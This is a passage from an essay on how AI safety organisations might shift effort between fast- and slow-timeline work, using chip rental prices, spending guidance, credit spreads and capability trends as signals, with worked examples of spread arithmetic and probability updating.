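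Drafting such plans early would also give the public a say. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* criticises the 2008 rescues because officials pushed them through with little public input.

Some preparation depends on why a bust happened. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* recommends studying why generative AI fell short, so that researchers can better judge the next technology that seems likely to lead to AGI. That makes sense if capabilities plateaued, but not if credit tightened while models kept improving. The essay also recommends working with AI ethics researchers on harms that today's systems already cause, which is useful in any scenario.

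The best split also depends on a person's position. Delaney suggests that staff at frontier labs and in key government jobs focus on very short timelines and that high-school students focus on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. Forethought's example of work for longer timelines is supporting candidates in state elections, who can take many years to reach national office.

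### Signs that effort should move

| Indicator | What it can show | What it can't show | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rental prices | Whether customers want more compute than owners can supply | Whether a rise comes from strong demand or blocked construction | Reflects today's market; a fall can come before builders cancel projects |
| Companies' spending guidance | How much they plan to spend | How much compute the money will buy | Leads new capacity by up to about two years, but can be slow to reflect weaker demand |
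| Credit spreads | Whether lenders doubt that borrowers will repay | Whether AI is still improving | Can lead cancelled projects by months, with false alarms |
| Capability trends | Whether released models are improving faster or slower | Why the pace changed, or what unreleased models can do | Lags a cut in compute by months or years |

A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a government borrowing for the same period. If a neocloud's bond yields 15% and a government bond yields 5%, the spread is 10 percentage points. Lenders who expect to recover 40% of their money after a default would break even if about 17% of such borrowers defaulted each year (10 ÷ 0.6). Lenders probably expect fewer defaults than that, because part of the spread rewards them for taking the risk. A guarantee from Nvidia could narrow the spread even if the neocloud gained no new customers.

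Of the four, capability trends are the most closely tied to the danger, but they lag a cut in compute, and measuring them takes more time. If the doubling time of the best time horizon lengthened from 4.3 to 8.6 months, the horizon after a year would be about 2.6 times shorter than on the old trend. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned more than a factor of 2.6, so a single measurement might not show that the rate of progress had halved.

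The indicators are more informative together. Falling guidance is a stronger reason to finish the bust plans if rents are falling too, because falling rents suggest weak demand and not just obstacles to building. If guidance and rents both rise while models improve faster, safety groups should move people to the overshoot tasks. In early December 2026, high yields on neocloud bonds justified preparing for a bust, but record spending and scarce chips gave little reason to move people away from fast-scenario work.

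A group can decide in advance how much a signal should change its estimate. Suppose it gives the slow scenario a 20% chance, and thinks a three-month fall in rents is 60% likely in that scenario and 20% likely in the fast one. After such a fall, the slow scenario's probability rises to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.16), or 43%. That is above the 25% threshold in the starting example but below the 57% threshold in a crowded field. If credit spreads then widen because lenders noticed the same fall in rents, the group should change its estimate very little.
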